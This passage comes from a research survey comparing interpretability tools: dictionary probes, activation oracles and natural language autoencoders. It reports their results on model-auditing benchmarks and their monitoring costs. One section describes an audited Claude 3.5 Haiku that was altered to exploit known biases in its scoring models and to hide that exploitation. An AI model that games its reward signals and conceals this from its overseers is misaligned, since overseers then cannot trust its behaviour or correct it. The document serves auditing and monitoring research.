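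Dictionary probes were expected to be more useful under difficult conditions, so the researchers also tested them with as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and wrong labels on up to half of the data. The probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, they often did worse than logistic regression.

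These models are about an eighth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the larger model. The results still give a rough idea of what to expect from Goodfire's dictionary. Width made little difference to the probes, so having only 65,536 features should not be a great handicap. A higher L0 helped, and Goodfire's L0 of 121 is close to the 114 of the dictionary used in the tests on altered texts. There is still reason to expect a loss, because w · ε is missing at any model size.

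Steering results are similar, with prompting beating even well-chosen Gemma features on AxBench. In both cases, researchers who can state what they want can usually get it more easily without a sparse autoencoder.

### Where readable features have an advantage

People can inspect the features that a dictionary probe uses, whereas an ordinary probe has thousands of unlabeled weights. Kantamneni and colleagues used these features to repair probes that did badly on altered texts. They had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. On a task about the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for objects in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on one about logical entailment. The researchers concluded that a third task needed all eight features.

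Readable features also helped them find spurious patterns and labelling mistakes in datasets, though simple methods without a dictionary gave similar results. They mention three earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders did help. One used them to remove bias from a classifier, another to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and the third to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code) when labelled data was scarce. Each study examined one case closely, and the alternatives used for comparison varied in quality.

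Dictionaries may be more useful when nobody has decided what to look for, because they don't need categories chosen beforehand, as probes do. *Qwen-Scope* uses them to compare collections of test questions. Running M models on N questions takes M × N runs, which requires a lot of compute. Alibaba's researchers instead record which features each question activates and use the set to represent what the benchmark tests. A benchmark is redundant if later questions activate few new features, and two benchmarks are similar if they activate mostly the same features. The same could be done with Goodfire's dictionary on Llama 3.3 70B, but the method would need to be compared with ordinary text embeddings, which also group similar questions without labels.

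### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Two newer tools describe activations in sentences, and both have versions for Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

| Tool | Layer it reads in Llama | What the user gets | Result on AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's dictionary | 50 | a list of labelled features | little benefit |
| activation oracle | 40 | answers to the user's questions | among the best tools that use activations |
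| natural language autoencoder | 53 | a short description | not among the tools tested |

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning a copy of Llama 3.3 70B to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, and took 90 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed for Kimi K2 Thinking, that would cost about $270. The researchers use the oracle on fine-tuned copies of Llama without training it further.

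The main worry about oracles is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding words from an activation and answers from those words, as any reader of the text could. An oracle can score well this way without showing anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, and it identifies problems with the standard training data. It proposes feeding in several layers and token positions, among other changes, and predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task.

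A natural language autoencoder does the same job as a sparse autoencoder but uses text where the other has features. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation x into a written description z. A second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover x from the description alone. Training makes

‖x − R(z)‖²

as small as possible on average. Nobody has to label the activations, and there is no fixed list of features. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes one for a 70-billion-parameter Llama that visitors can use.

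Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this method with a sparse autoencoder in an audit of the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku. This model had learned from invented research papers that the models used to score AI replies have known biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the altered model knew it was exploiting known errors in the scoring models.

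Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The comparison somewhat favours the natural language autoencoder, because the researchers started its two language models from copies of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on the invented papers. The sparse autoencoder started without this advantage, and the researchers then trained both tools only on generic text.

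The layer also mattered. When the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder about two thirds of the way through Haiku, its descriptions still mentioned individual biases but no longer mentioned scoring models. The public Llama version reads layer 53 of 80, also about two thirds of the way through, and Goodfire's dictionary reads a slightly earlier layer. If Llama resembles Haiku in this respect, both tools may miss the general idea behind a model's behaviour.

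Written descriptions are easier to use than feature lists, but they can be false. For example, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions because the text is about his dynasty. A sparse autoencoder computes its feature strengths from the activation with a simple calculation, which is less likely to introduce false details, although the feature labels can still be wrong. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims on Qwen3 8B by having another model reward true statements and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

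Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training improved reconstruction but made some auditing results worse. Sparse autoencoders have the same gap between reconstruction and usefulness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example in which one system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

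Like Goodfire's dictionary, the new tools have to work on models that have changed since the tools were trained. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 fine-tuned models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers made for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is good evidence that verbalizers still work after light fine-tuning, at least when the secret is a single common word.

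Monitoring with a dictionary still takes far less computation than monitoring with a verbalizer. A verbalizer is as large as the model whose activations it explains, and it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that takes about 35 trillion multiplications per explained token, compared with about 540 million for Goodfire's encoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run a verbalizer on every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A dictionary could scan the whole transcript and pick out a few places for the verbalizer to describe. Researchers could use AuditBench's public models to test whether this combination finds more than either tool does alone.
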